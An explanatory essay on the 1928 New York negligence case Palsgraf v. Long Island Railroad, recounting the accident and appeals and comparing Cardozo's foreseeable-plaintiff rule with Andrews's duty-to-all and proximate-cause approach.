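# Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad and whether duties of care reach only foreseeable people

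## What happened to Helen Palsgraf, and what must a negligence claim show?

*Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* is a negligence case decided in 1928 by the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. Negligence law lets people claim money from someone whose carelessness injured them. Helen Palsgraf was waiting for a train when railroad employees, helping a passenger onto a different one, knocked a package out of his arms. The package held fireworks, which exploded, and a heavy scale fell on her. The court ruled four to three that the railroad owed her nothing, because its employees had no reason to think that their handling of the passenger put her in danger. The dispute was about whether people owe a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure others, only to those they could have foreseen hurting.

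### The accident

On Sunday, August 24, 1924, Helen Palsgraf, a 40-year-old janitor and housekeeper, was taking her daughters Elizabeth, 15, and Lillian, 12, to Rockaway Beach. She had paid the fare and was standing on the platform at East New York station in Brooklyn when a train for another destination stopped. As it pulled out, two men ran to catch it. The first got on without trouble. The second jumped for the car with a package under his arm and looked about to fall. A guard on the train, who had held the door open, reached out to help him in, and a guard on the platform pushed him from behind.

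The guards dislodged the package, which fell onto the rails. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo (1928), in *Palsgraf v Long Is. R.R. Co*, described it as about fifteen inches long and covered by a newspaper, with nothing in its appearance to suggest that it contained fireworks. The fireworks went off, and a tall coin-operated scale for weighing passengers fell on Palsgraf.

The next day's *New York Times* reported the explosion on its front page and listed Palsgraf, suffering from shock, among thirteen people injured. None of them stayed overnight in the hospital. She later testified that the scale had hit her in the side, that she took a taxi home, and that she trembled for several days and then began to stammer. She had stopped working by mid-1926 and was still stammering at trial, though neither Court of Appeals opinion mentions the stammer. A neurologist who examined her for the trial diagnosed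 traumatic hysteria and expected it to continue until about the end of the lawsuit.

### The verdict and the two appeals

Palsgraf sued that October, and the trial took two days in May 1927. Her lawyer, Matthew Wood, argued that the guards had been careless in how they handled the man with the package. William Prosser, who wrote a leading textbook on the law of injuries, later pointed out that she was a paying customer, so the railroad might also have owed her some care over a scale that toppled so easily. Wood did not make that argument.

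The trial judge, Burt Jay Humphrey, told the jurors that the railroad had no duty to look inside passengers' packages, since if it searched everyone "none of us would be able to get anywhere" (transcript quoted in Little, 2007, *Palsgraf Revisited (Again)*). He asked them to decide whether the guards had done something that careful trainmen would not do, or failed to do something that careful trainmen would do.

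The railroad called no witnesses, which Richard Posner, a federal judge who wrote a book on Cardozo's reputation, described as a "bargain-basement defense." The jury deliberated for two hours and 35 minutes, including lunch, and awarded Palsgraf $6,000, roughly $111,000 in 2025 money. The railroad asked Humphrey to set the verdict aside, arguing that it went against the weight of the evidence. In an email posted by the magazine Commonweal, William Manz, a law professor who wrote a history of the case, wrote that Humphrey said it was a close call but let the verdict stand. Manz suspects that sympathy for Palsgraf played a part.

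The first appeal went to the Appellate Division, New York's intermediate court, which upheld the verdict 3–2 in December 1927. Justice Albert Seeger, writing for the majority, thought the jury could have found it careless to help a man onto a moving train. Justice Edward Lazansky, dissenting, accepted that the guards had been careless but considered their carelessness too remote from the injury, because the man who carried explosives into a crowded station had been careless in his own right.

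That split entitled the railroad to a second appeal. On May 29, 1928, the Court of Appeals reversed, 4–3. Cardozo wrote the majority opinion, which Judges Pound, Lehman and Kellogg joined. Judge William Andrews wrote the dissent, which Judges Crane and O'Brien joined. The court dismissed Palsgraf's complaint and ordered her to pay the railroad's costs of $559.60, which Posner estimated was about a year's pay for her. A former chief counsel of the railroad told Manz that it would not have tried to collect, so she may never have paid.

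Thirteen judges across three courts ruled on the case. Prosser (1953) noted in *Palsgraf Revisited* that seven of them sided with Palsgraf, at least in thinking that a jury should decide the matter. The other six included the majority of four on the final court, which ruled against her.

### What nobody knows for certain

Accounts differ on how far Palsgraf was from the explosion. Cardozo wrote that the scale was "at the other end of the platform, many feet away." Andrews wrote that the record gave no distance and guessed 25 or 30 feet, adding "Perhaps less." The *Times* reported that the scale was "more than ten feet away." Wood asked the Court of Appeals to rehear the case, partly on this ground. He argued that Cardozo had confused Palsgraf with her daughter Lillian, who had gone to buy a paper at a newsstand at the far end of the platform.

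The court refused. Its order, the New York Court of Appeals' *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company* (1928), gives one sentence of reasoning: even if she stood nearer than the opinion suggested, she was not so near that anyone would have foreseen injury to her from a falling package not known to contain explosives. For the majority, then, the exact distance did not matter. Little agrees, and cites Manz's book for the same conclusion. Little goes further and takes the order as proof that Andrews accepted the point too, which is more than the order can bear. Andrews and the other two dissenters concurred only "in result." They agreed not to rehear the case and did not adopt the majority's reason. (Andrews's dissent does come close to granting the point, but only as something that "we might not believe" about how the average person would see the risk.)

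It is also unclear whether the blast or panicked people on the platform knocked the scale over. Herbert Gerhardt, an engraver who was there, testified that the scale was "blown right to pieces," which suggests the blast did. A stampede would have added a step between the package and the injury, and might have helped the railroad argue that the connection was too indirect. But its lawyers conceded the point in their brief, which Andrews quotes as calling the explosion "the direct cause of the plaintiff's injuries," and the appeal went ahead on that basis.

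Smaller details have changed in the retelling. Witnesses remembered a large package, but Cardozo described it as small. *What is a Tort?*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes the scale as landing on Palsgraf's head.

The gap that matters most for the law is that nobody established exactly what the guards did wrong. The jury gave no reasons. Wood pointed, among other things, to the train's leaving with its doors open. The railroad replied that the man had already thrown himself at the train, and that the guards could hardly stand by without helping him. Andrews took the guards' carelessness as settled. Cardozo doubted that they had wronged even the man with the package, but assumed for the sake of argument that they had. That assumption may well be false, though the case is famous for what follows from it.

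### The parts of a negligence claim

If a driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist crossing on green, breaking her leg, the cyclist must prove five things to win a negligence claim.

1. Duty of care. The driver had a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure her. Nobody would bother to contest this, because drivers plainly owe care to other people on the road.
2. Breach. The driver's conduct fell short of the reasonable care that he owed. Running the light will normally settle it.
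3. Cause in fact. Her leg would not have broken if he had stopped. If she had already fallen and broken it before the car reached her, she cannot recover for the leg, however badly he drove.
4. Proximate cause. This is the legal test that decides which of the harms that flow from a careless act the actor must answer for. A broken leg passes easily. But suppose that in the hospital she meets a man who, two years later, swindles her out of her savings. Without the red light they would never have met, and still no court would send the driver the bill.
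5. Damage. She suffered actual harm. Had the car missed her by an inch, the driver would have been just as careless and she would have had nothing to sue for.

Lawyers divide the claim in different ways, though the substance is much the same. In a 1974 ruling that Little quotes, the Illinois Supreme Court named three parts: a duty that the defendant owed to the plaintiff, a breach of that duty, and an injury "proximately resulting from the ..." A claimant who fails on any part loses the claim.

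Whether a duty exists is a question of law, so judges decide it. Juries usually decide breach and causation, unless the judge thinks the evidence allows only one answer. Four judges could therefore overturn a verdict that twelve jurors had reached after hearing the witnesses. They ruled that there had been no claim for a jury to consider, without saying that the jury had misjudged the guards.

Palsgraf had support for most of the elements on this list. She had a bruised side and a stammer that two doctors had testified about. The railroad conceded that the explosion had hurt her, and there would have been no explosion if the package had stayed in the man's arms. The jury had found the guards careless. That left duty and proximate cause. Lazansky would have rejected her claim on proximate cause, but Cardozo rejected it on duty and so never reached proximate cause.

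### Reasonable foreseeability

Both of those parts depend on reasonable foreseeability. A risk is reasonably foreseeable if a careful person in the actor's position would have seen it as a real risk. This standard is objective, so it does not matter whether the actor saw the risk.

A defendant can be negligent even if he sincerely tried to be careful. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, explained why this matters in a passage of *The Common Law* (1881) that Open Casebook's *The Modern Negligence Standard* reprints. He imagined a defendant who testifies that he thought hard about what a prudent man would do, reached the best judgment he could, and acted on it. If fault were a matter of personal moral failing, a jury that believed him would have to find in his favor. Under negligence law, however, a driver who sincerely thought he could beat the light is still at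 fault if a careful driver would have known better.

The same standard also protects people, because it does not expect anyone to know what a careful person would not have known. A guard who missed a fuse sticking out of the newspaper would have had no excuse, but there was no fuse. All seven judges of the Court of Appeals accepted that the guards could not have known what was in the package.

Two further limits follow from the definition. Foreseeability is judged from the moment of acting, so the fact that an accident happened does not show that anyone should have foreseen it. In a 2003 opinion that Little quotes, the Michigan Supreme Court contrasted the right test with a "could-it-have-been-avoided" test, which judges by hindsight. The risk must also be more than a bare possibility. Any parcel might contain explosives. Little notes that almost everyone on the platform that day was carrying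 a parcel or bag, and guards who had to treat each one as a possible bomb could not have run a railroad. No formula fixes how likely a harm must be to count as foreseeable, and much of the later argument about the case comes from that.

Courts use foreseeability at more than one point in a negligence claim. It helps them decide whether the defendant breached a duty. The American Law Institute's current Restatement, a summary of US common law that influences courts but does not bind them, lists the main factors for breach as the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of preventing it. Open Casebook's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur* sets out the provision. Many courts also use foreseeability to judge proximate cause. Neither use settles whether the person suing must be someone who could foreseeably have been hurt.

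### The question that divided the judges

The person who sues for negligence is usually someone the careless act foreseeably endangered. For example, a driver who runs a red light endangers cyclists, and a cyclist sues. At East New York station, a careful guard pushing a man onto a moving train would have seen that the man might fall, that his package might break, or that someone right beside him might get knocked over, but would not have thought of any danger to Helen Palsgraf, who was standing by the scale.

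Cardozo said Palsgraf could not sue even if the guards were careless towards the man with the package, because she had to show a wrong to herself and the guards had done her none. Andrews said she could sue, because everyone owes the world at large a duty not to endanger others unreasonably, and anyone hurt by a breach of that duty can sue if the breach was the proximate cause of the injury.

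## Why did Cardozo say the railroad owed her no duty?

Cardozo rejected Palsgraf's claim on duty alone. Written out in steps, his argument is short:

1. To win, a claimant must show a wrong to herself. A wrong to someone else is not enough, and neither is conduct that is merely antisocial.
2. In negligence, a wrong to her means the breach of a duty of care owed to her.
3. The risk that a careful person would perceive fixes what the duty requires, and it also fixes the people to whom the actor owes it.
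4. A careful guard would have perceived no risk to Palsgraf in knocking a parcel wrapped in newspaper onto the rails.
5. So the guards breached no duty to her and did not wrong her, and she has no claim.

The conclusion follows if the four premises are true.

"No duty" is shorthand for Cardozo's view of one act, the guards' handling of the package, about which he wrote, "Relatively to her it was not negligence at all." The railroad owed Palsgraf care in other ways, and she could have sued if a guard had run into her with a luggage cart. Cardozo's sentence could just as well mean that the guards had a duty to her and did not breach it. The difference matters because judges decide duty and juries usually decide breach. Cardozo accepted that the range of foreseeable danger is sometimes a jury question, when people could reasonably draw different conclusions. By overturning the verdict, he was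 therefore claiming that no reasonable jury could have found the guards negligent towards her, as White (2014) points out in *The Emergence and Doctrinal Development of Tort Law, 1870–1930*.

Premise 4 is still fairly well supported, because a guard who had no reason to expect a blast had no reason to work out how far it would reach. This holds even though, as White objects, Palsgraf was close enough for the blast to reach her.

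### The examples

Cardozo imagines a guard who stumbles over what looks like a bundle of old newspapers on the platform but is actually a can of dynamite. People are free to kick rubbish, so the guard has done nothing wrong to anyone, and Cardozo expects his readers to agree that a passenger hurt at the far end of the platform cannot sue. He then replaces the bundle with a suitcase that a porter has put down, presumably with the same contents. Now the guard may have wronged the suitcase's owner, and on Palsgraf's theory the distant passenger could sue. Cardozo thinks it absurd for her protection to depend on whether a stranger owned the thing the guard tripped over, since she stood in the same place and faced the same hidden danger both times.

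This is the best argument in the opinion, and it supports premise 1, that Palsgraf must show a wrong to herself. Her side can reply that although the passenger's position is the same in both cases, the guard's is not. He was careless with the suitcase, so if one of them has to bear the loss, it may as well be him. That is a respectable reason to make him pay, but it rests more on his fault than on any duty he owed the passenger in particular.

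Cardozo's second example is a driver who speeds through a crowded city street. He agrees that the driving is wrongful, but only because a careful person would see the danger to other travelers. The same driving on a race course would not be wrongful. This supports the first half of premise 3, that perceivable risk determines how much care a person must take. It does not support the second half, because it leaves open who may sue when the driver on the crowded street hurts a person he could not have foreseen.

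Cardozo supports that second half with the example of a man who jostles his neighbor in a crowd. The neighbor is carrying a bomb, which falls and explodes, injuring people at the outer edge. Cardozo says that the jostler has not violated their rights and that the man who brought the bomb is the one who wronged them. In Palsgraf's case that would be the man with the fireworks, whom nobody had made much effort to identify. Most readers will agree about the jostler, but possibly for the wrong reason, which is that bumping into someone in a crowd is hardly careless. If he was not careless, Andrews would not hold him liable either. A fair test of premise 3 needs a man who shoves his neighbor hard for no reason, and then it is much less obvious that the people at the edge should have no claim against him.

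Cardozo also compares the guard's carelessness with a deliberate act. Even if the guard had thrown the parcel down on purpose, he would not, as far as he could tell, have been threatening Palsgraf, and Cardozo says that liability for an accident can be no greater than liability for the same act done deliberately. The comparison is sound, but it persuades only people who already agree with him, because anyone who thinks the careless guard should pay Palsgraf will think the same of a guard who threw the parcel down on purpose.

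### Why she could not borrow the package owner's claim

Cardozo argued that even if the guards had wronged the man with the package, Palsgraf could not recover for that wrong, because she had to sue "for a wrong personal to her." The law does let some claims pass from one person to another. For example, an insurer that pays for a burnt house can take over the owner's right to sue whoever carelessly started the fire, which lawyers call subrogation. But no claim had passed to Palsgraf from the man, who was a stranger running for a train.

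The guards were trying to keep the passenger with the parcel safe, and in Cardozo's view they never put him in danger, so at most they could have wronged him by damaging his parcel. Palsgraf was suing over a different kind of interest, the safety of her own body. Cardozo says that this difference only adds emphasis to his argument, and that she would have lost even if both interests had been bodily.

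He then argues from history that medieval law had no claim for negligence. A person with a bodily injury could sue only in trespass, which required direct and personal aggression, and negligence developed later as an offshoot. On this account, the person suing has always complained of a wrong done to himself, while criminal law deals with wrongs to the public. This history is weak support because Cardozo himself calls liability for less direct harm "a plant of later growth." The law had already dropped the requirement that harm be direct, so its history doesn't show that it had to keep the requirement that the wrong be personal to the plaintiff.

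The larger problem is that Cardozo's objection to borrowed claims doesn't refute Andrews's position. Andrews agreed that Palsgraf's claim had to be her own, and he thought it was, because the guards owed a duty of care to everyone, including her.

### Why causation was "foreign" to the case

Cardozo called the law of causation "foreign" to the case because a court must find a wrong before it can measure the consequences. The court therefore had to decide the question of duty before proximate cause.

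Cardozo had not always considered duty before proximate cause. *Benjamin Cardozo as Paradigmatic Tort Lawmaker* (Kaufman, 1999) describes how he alternated between the two over a dozen years. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), he held that a car maker owed a duty of care to a driver who had bought his car from a dealer, because the maker could foresee that someone other than the dealer would ride in it. Foreseeability widened liability in that case. Later the same year, he decided *Perry v. Rochester Lime*, in which a company had illegally stored blasting caps in a chest by the Erie Canal and left it open one night. Two boys took a box of the caps, which exploded the next day, killing them and an eight-year-old who had no part in the theft. Cardozo ruled against the eight-year-old's family without asking whether the company owed him a duty. He accepted that the company had done wrong but held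 that this was not the proximate cause of the death, since a theft was possible but not probable.

By the mid-1920s, according to Kaufman, Cardozo was trying to make distance and time, usually treated as part of proximate cause, part of the question of duty. Why he preferred duty is uncertain. White suspects that he had come to see proximate cause as an intractable puzzle and wanted to avoid it, but also quotes Kaufman's biography of Cardozo as saying that nobody can settle why. Cardozo did not need the change to overrule a jury. *Perry* had never reached a jury, and he kept it from one on proximate cause alone.

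White also argues that the change failed, because asking what risks a careful guard would perceive means asking what a push might cause, which is still a causal judgment. Such judgments also depend on how one describes the event. Cardozo asked about a guard who damages one man's parcel and thereby hurts someone else. White would ask about a guard who negligently causes an explosion in a station and hurts a passenger nearby, which is an equally true description. But White's version is an unfair test of the guard's foresight, since it includes the explosion, which he could not have expected. White's objection still holds in part, because a judge has to choose how broadly to describe a risk before deciding who was exposed to it, and Cardozo gave no rule for choosing.

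### What he left open

Kaufman remarks that the opinion lacks Cardozo's usual qualifications. That is true of the central rule, but Cardozo left much about its limits unsettled.

Cardozo recognized a few survivals of older law under which people act at their peril, meaning that they are liable even for harm they could not have foreseen. Shooting comes close to this, because a bullet is so dangerous to anyone who may come within reach, however unexpectedly, that the person firing must look out for people almost as if he were insuring them. Cardozo suggested that the same idea might explain transferred intent, where someone attacks one person and injures another by mistake. He also said that a person who lets loose a force known to be destructive is not always excused because it takes an unexpected path. None of this applied to the guards, because they did not know that they were handling anything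 destructive.

The most important question Cardozo left open is how much someone can recover if the actor could have foreseen hurting them. He assumed, "without deciding," that such a person might recover for every consequence, "however novel or extraordinary." He cited *Polemis*, a 1921 English case in which workers unloading a ship carelessly let a plank fall into the hold. The plank struck a spark, which lit benzine vapor and burned the ship. The court made the company chartering the ship pay for all the damage, although nobody could have foreseen a fire.

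Combined with his rule about duty, that leads to an odd result. If a woman had been standing right beside the man with the package, a careful guard would have seen that a clumsy push might knock her over, so he would have owed her care. If the blast had injured her and Palsgraf equally badly, she might have recovered for everything and Palsgraf for nothing, though the guard could not have foreseen the explosion in either case. If it is unfair to hold the railroad liable for an unforeseeable blast, it is hard to see why it becomes fair because the woman was also at risk of being knocked over.

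Cardozo could have closed most of this gap by requiring the injury, as well as the person, to be foreseeable. He came close when he wrote that there was "room for argument" about conduct that threatens slight damage to property and ends in bodily injury, but he declined to go into the question. In 1961 the Privy Council, a London court hearing an appeal from Australia, rejected *Polemis* and limited liability to foreseeable kinds of damage.

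### The meeting of October 1927

Seven months before the ruling, Cardozo discussed a very similar case at a meeting on the American Law Institute's first Restatement of Torts. Francis Bohlen, the law professor in charge of the draft, met with advisers from October 20 to 23, 1927. Cardozo had declined the title of adviser and came only on the last day. According to White, Bohlen's draft already contained the rule that someone who is careless towards one person is not liable to another whom he could not have foreseen harming.

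In one case Bohlen put to the group, a driver on a private driveway carelessly runs over a wrapped box that is obviously worth something. The box holds explosives that the homeowner had ordered for blasting, and the explosion wrecks the house and injures the homeowner. Cardozo eventually said that the driver would be liable for the box, however valuable it was, and for nothing else. The driver had "not been negligent towards any other interest," since he had no reason to think that running over a box would threaten a building.

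In another, a driver speeds along a street, endangering the people on it, and hits a box that unexpectedly contains dynamite. Debris strikes a man washing windows ten stories up, and he falls on a pedestrian. Cardozo held the driver liable to the pedestrian because careless driving threatens pedestrians with bodily injury, and this pedestrian had suffered one, though in an unusual way. Green disagreed because he thought the duty to drive carefully does not cover the risk of being hit by someone falling from ten stories up. White places Hand and Thurston in the discussion but does not record what either of them said.

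Bohlen asked only about the pedestrian. The window washer fell ten stories, but by Cardozo's reasoning he would presumably recover nothing from the driver, because a careful driver would not have thought him in danger.

The driveway case is the more revealing of the two because the injured man owned the box. The driver plainly owed him some care, yet Cardozo still refused him damages for his injuries and his house. In October 1927, then, Cardozo was asking which interest the driver had put at risk. By May 1928 he was asking which person had been put at risk, and he left the question about interests undecided. Under the published rule, the driver owed the owner of the box a duty, and the owner may even recover for the house.

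The dates suggest that the advisers did not debate Palsgraf's own case in front of Cardozo, despite a well-known story that they did. The Appellate Division heard her case on October 21, during the advisers' meeting, but did not rule until December 9. When the advisers next met, a few days later, Cardozo was hearing cases in Albany. White says that nobody knows whether those present in October were aware of her appeal.

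Cardozo's ruling certainly influenced the Restatement. The advisers argued at length over whether to adopt it and, Prosser reports, approved it by a narrow vote. The 1934 Restatement required, for liability, conduct that was negligent towards the injured person or a group to which that person belonged. Its illustration resembled Palsgraf, with a railroad employee, a package of fireworks and a platform scale thirty feet away.

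### Does a duty have to run only to the people at risk?

The weak point is the second half of premise 3, that an actor owes care only to the people he could have seen to be at risk. Cardozo supports it by saying that "risk imports relation," meaning that a risk is always a risk to someone. That is true, but it doesn't establish the limit on duty. Reckless driving is a crime because it endangers people on the road, yet the driver answers for it to the state, on behalf of everyone. Private duties can work the same way. If someone promises a friend to look after her elderly father, the risks to the father determine what the promise requires, but the promise is owed to the friend. Since a duty can protect one person and be owed to another, Cardozo needs another reason why the two must be the same in negligence.

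Andrews agreed that negligence involves a relationship between people, but said that the relationship is with those whom the careless act in fact injures. Cardozo's remarks about risk do not rule out this view.

Another reason might be that people cannot be expected to look out for those they have no cause to think about. Cardozo wrote that human nature would have to be "transformed" before anyone could live by such a standard. But Andrews's rule would not have required the guards to foresee anything more. On the assumption both judges shared, the guards already had enough reason not to knock the package loose, and if they had acted on it, Palsgraf would not have been hurt. The judges differ over who may collect damages afterwards. There may be good policy grounds for keeping that group small, such as the total damages owed, but Cardozo did not offer them. In a 1930 article that White quotes,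 Green complained that Cardozo had taken the case "into the realm of metaphysics" when the court should have decided openly how to share out the risks of modern transport.

A better reason comes from what it means to wrong someone. *What is a Tort?* describes a duty, in the sense Cardozo seems to have had in mind, as largely evidence-relative, meaning it depends on what the actor had reason to believe. To wrong a person in this sense is to give her too little weight when deciding what to do. The guards had no reason to suspect a danger to Palsgraf, so they could not have given it too little weight. Read this way, premise 3 is plausible, and later defenders of Cardozo have built on the idea.

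If a "wrong" is mistreatment of this kind, premise 1 is no longer obvious, because Palsgraf may not have to show one. *What is a Tort?* argues that she does not, since a careless person can owe compensation for infringing someone's right not to be injured, whether or not he mistreated her. If a "wrong" is instead the infringement of that right, premise 1 is easy to accept, but the guards' inability to foresee harm to Palsgraf no longer shows that they did her no wrong. Cardozo accused Palsgraf's side of relying on the "shifting meanings" of the word "wrong." His own argument works only if the word means mistreatment throughout, and he never explained why negligence law should use it that way.

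## Why did Andrews say the duty is owed to everyone?

Andrews thought the guards wronged Palsgraf by doing something careless that injured her, even if a careful guard would not have thought of her. He used proximate cause to decide how far their liability went.

### The driver on Broadway

Andrews argues that someone who drives down Broadway at a reckless speed is negligent whether he hits an approaching car or misses it by an inch. Andrews takes this to mean that the driving is a wrong to the public, including people who might have been in the way but were not. He concludes that due care exists to protect society from unnecessary danger, and not "to protect A, B or C alone."

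The near miss doesn't prove that the duty is owed to everyone. Cardozo could agree that the driver breached a duty before he hit anything, but say that he owed it to the people in the approaching car. Palsgraf also differs from the people who were absent from Broadway. They would have been in obvious danger if they had been there, whereas she was at the station and seemed to be in none.

Andrews has better evidence in claims that courts already allowed. Children could recover when someone negligently killed their father, and a husband could recover for the loss of his injured wife's services, even though the careless act had not physically endangered the children or the husband. Andrews writes that saying the wrongdoer was careless towards the husband as well is "merely an attempt to fit facts to theory." He likewise thinks that someone who carelessly starts a house fire injures the insurer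 as well as the owner.

These claims show that the law sometimes compensates people who were never in the danger zone. But each depends on a wrong to someone else, and if the father was partly to blame for his own death, his children might get nothing, as one would expect if they were relying on his claim. Andrews explains this by saying that the father's fault stops the other person's negligence from being the proximate cause of the children's loss. This explanation is strained, because the negligence helped to kill the father whether or not he was also at fault.

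Andrews also cited one of Cardozo's own decisions against him. In *Perry*, the case of the stolen blasting caps, Cardozo had rejected the claim for lack of proximate cause. Andrews thought proximate cause would have been irrelevant unless the company's carelessness was already a wrong to the boy. This is a fair point about how the court used to reason, although judges often assume a duty exists and decide on an easier ground.

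Older English authority also supported Andrews. Goodhart (1930), in *The Unforeseeable Consequences of a Negligent Act*, sided with Cardozo but traced the rival view to an 1870 appeal, *Smith v. London & South Western Railway*. During a hot summer, railway workers had left heaps of hedge trimmings beside the line. The heaps caught fire, probably from an engine's spark, and a high wind carried the flames across a field and a road to a cottage 200 yards away. All seven appeal judges held the railway liable. Some thought it should have foreseen the danger to the cottage, but three said that whether it should have done so did not matter once it had been negligent. Goodhart found that many leading writers had cited the case with approval, so Andrews's view in 1928 was closer to the textbooks than Cardozo's.

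Andrews thought the duty is owed to everyone, but that a breach gives a claim only to people whose rights it injures. He can therefore answer Cardozo's complaint that Palsgraf's side had confused negligence with crime. The state can punish a reckless driver who hits nobody, but only someone he injures can sue him.

### What the duty leaves out

Andrews's duty to the whole world forbids only acts that unreasonably threaten someone, so it would not make people pay for every accident they cause. In one of Cardozo's examples, a guard stumbles over disguised dynamite, injuring a passenger. The guard has breached no duty, because a careful person would have seen no danger to anybody, so the passenger loses under Andrews's rule too. If the guard carelessly trips over a suitcase instead, Andrews would let the passenger sue, subject to proximate cause.

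Foreseeability therefore matters to Andrews from the start, because it helps decide whether the act was careless. Little stresses this, reading him as saying that the actor must first owe a duty to one identifiable person, which then extends to anyone the act hurts. Andrews words it slightly differently, describing a standing duty to everyone that people break only when they do something unreasonably dangerous. The two versions lead to the same results.

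*The Riddle of the Palsgraf Case* (Cowan, 1938) places Andrews's rule between liability for all harm, however caused, and liability only to people the actor could have foreseen hurting. Cowan calls the rule in effect a kind of strict liability (liability without fault) that applies only if the actor was careless towards somebody.

The act must also injure a right. A landowner has no general duty to make his land safe for trespassers, so a trespasser who falls into a hole may have no claim. If the law requires a railroad to fence its tracks against cattle, a person who wanders onto them cannot sue over the missing fence.

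The fence example is awkward for Andrews. The railroad has plainly broken a rule, but the injured person still loses because the rule was for someone else's benefit. Cardozo could say the same of the duty to handle boarding passengers carefully. Andrews's best answer comes from the same fence case, *Di Caprio*, in which the court had said that breaking a general rule about how carefully to do one's job is evidence of negligence towards everyone. He could say that a fencing law has a narrow purpose, while the ordinary duty of care does not. That distinction is reasonable, but it assumes that the ordinary duty is general, which is the point in dispute.

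### Where liability stops

If the guards owed a duty to everyone, something other than duty has to limit their liability. Andrews compares an act to a stone that a boy throws into a pond, changing the pond's history "to all eternity." In another of his examples, an overturned lantern burns down all of Chicago. The lantern caused the loss of the last building, but a court may still decline to call it the proximate cause. Courts stop tracing consequences at some point for reasons of convenience, public policy and "a rough sense of justice." Andrews admits that this is "practical politics" rather than logic.

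Andrews's evidence is New York's rule about fires. If a railroad carelessly sets fire to a man's haystack and the sparks burn down both his house and his neighbor's, the man can recover and the neighbor cannot, even though the fire harmed them equally directly. The rule went back to *Ryan v. New York Central Railroad* (1866). As Kaufman recounts, the court in *Ryan* accepted that fires often spread, but feared that making people pay for every house would mean "the destruction of all civilized society." New York had refused compensation for harm that almost anyone could have foreseen, because the bill might be too large. This supports Andrews's claim that courts draw the line on policy grounds. It also shows how harsh such a line can be, and Andrews admitted that people might regret where the court had put it.

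Andrews offers no formula for drawing the line. He gives a list of "hints," which come to roughly these questions:

- Would the injury have happened without the careless act? If so, the act is not its proximate cause.
- Did a natural and continuous sequence lead from the act to the injury?
- Was the act a substantial factor in producing the injury?
- Was the connection direct, or did too many other causes intervene?
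- How remote was the injury in time and space?
- Would people usually expect such a cause to produce such a result, or could a prudent person have foreseen it?

The question about remoteness draws on another of Cardozo's opinions, *Bird v. St. Paul Fire & Marine* (1918), an insurance case. A fire beneath freight cars loaded with ammunition in New York harbor led to two explosions, and the shock wave from the second damaged a boat 1,000 feet away. Kaufman explains that Cardozo refused to make the boat's insurer pay for fire damage, partly because the fire was so far off. Andrews considers distance because the farther away or the later an injury happens, the more likely other causes have played a part.

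The answers to most of these questions favor Palsgraf. She would not have been hurt without the explosion. She was standing fairly close to it, and the scale fell almost at once. The only intervening cause Andrews saw was that the blast knocked over a scale instead of her.

Andrews does not address how unexpected it was that the guards' careless push would lead to an explosion. The railroad had conceded only that the explosion directly caused Palsgraf's injuries. He also leaves out the carelessness of the man who brought fireworks into a crowded station, which had persuaded Justice Lazansky in the lower court that the guards' part was too remote. Andrews could reply that the man had been careless before the guards touched him, so his carelessness did not come between the push and the injury, but it was still an important part of why she was hurt.

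Andrews concluded only that he could not rule, as a matter of law, that Palsgraf's injuries were not the proximate result of the guards' negligence. In his view, that was enough to uphold her verdict.

### The chauffeur and the car full of dynamite

Andrews tests the two approaches on an example from an unpublished manuscript by a writer he does not name. A chauffeur carelessly hits a car full of dynamite, though he has no way of knowing what it carries, and the dynamite explodes.

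The blast kills A, who is walking on the sidewalk nearby. The manuscript would allow this claim, as would Cardozo's rule. A careful driver knows that a crash can injure people on the sidewalk, so the chauffeur owed A care. The explosion was unforeseeable, but Cardozo was willing to assume that someone in A's position could recover even for extraordinary consequences. Andrews agrees that the chauffeur is liable for the explosion's direct effects.

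B is sitting at a window in the building opposite when flying glass cuts him. The manuscript leaves his claim to the court or jury. Under Cardozo's rule, the question would be whether an ordinary crash, without any dynamite, endangers someone sitting there, and reasonable people could disagree. Andrews doesn't discuss B separately, but under his rule the chauffeur owed B a duty, as he did everyone else, and B was close to a blast that hurt him directly.

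Glass also cuts C, who is at a window a block away. In the manuscript, his claim fails because no careful driver would expect a crash to hurt anyone at that distance. Andrews objects that C "had the right to sit in his office, secure from such dangers." He says C can lose only if the injury was not the proximate result of the bad driving. He never quite says that C should win, but his reasoning favors C, since he adds that an injury a block away "might be reasonably expected" given an explosion.

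Ten blocks away, the noise startles a nursemaid, who drops a baby onto the sidewalk. Everyone agrees that the baby cannot recover. The majority's reason is that the chauffeur was not negligent towards the baby. Andrews thinks the chauffeur was negligent towards the baby, but that the claim fails on proximate cause. He doesn't say which of his questions about proximate cause settles it, but the distance and the nursemaid's reaction both count against the claim.

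Cardozo did not discuss the chauffeur, so the middle column below applies his rule to the example.

| Injured person | Under Cardozo's rule | Under Andrews's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A, on the sidewalk nearby | Recovers, because a crash foreseeably endangers people there | Recovers, because the blast killed A directly |
| B, at a window opposite | Uncertain: would a crash alone seem to endanger someone there? | Probably recovers, because B was close and the injury direct |
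| C, at a window a block away | Loses, because the chauffeur owed C no duty | Undecided, but an explosion could be expected to hurt people at that distance |
| The baby, ten blocks away | Loses, because the chauffeur owed the baby no duty | Loses, because the injury was too remote |
| Helen Palsgraf | Loses, because a falling parcel did not seem to endanger her | Keeps her verdict, because an explosion could be expected to hurt someone that close |

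By Andrews's estimate, Palsgraf was about as close to her explosion as B would be to his. She still does worse than B under Cardozo's rule, because a car crash threatens a much wider area than a dropped parcel. This difference largely disappears under Andrews's rule, because he measures the danger from the explosion in both cases.

In the baby's case, the two rules give the same result for different reasons. Cowan argued, correctly, that this could happen much more often, because a judge can deny a claim under Cardozo's rule by placing the person outside the foreseeable danger, or under Andrews's rule by calling the same injury remote. But Cowan also expected more claimants to win under Andrews's rule, and C's claim shows why.

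### Is the line arbitrary?

Andrews himself calls the limit set by proximate cause "an uncertain and wavering line," and admits that judges have little except common sense to guide them. His critics thought this was not good enough. Goodhart pointed out that one judge had described causation as a chain, another as a net, and Andrews as a stream joined by its tributaries. For Goodhart, causation was a "labyrinthine maze," and a legal idea that judges can explain only through conflicting comparisons may not be valid. Hylton (2012), in *New Private Law Theory and Tort Law*, reads Cardozo's opinion as an attempt to make a special class of these cases more predictable by having judges instead of juries decide them.

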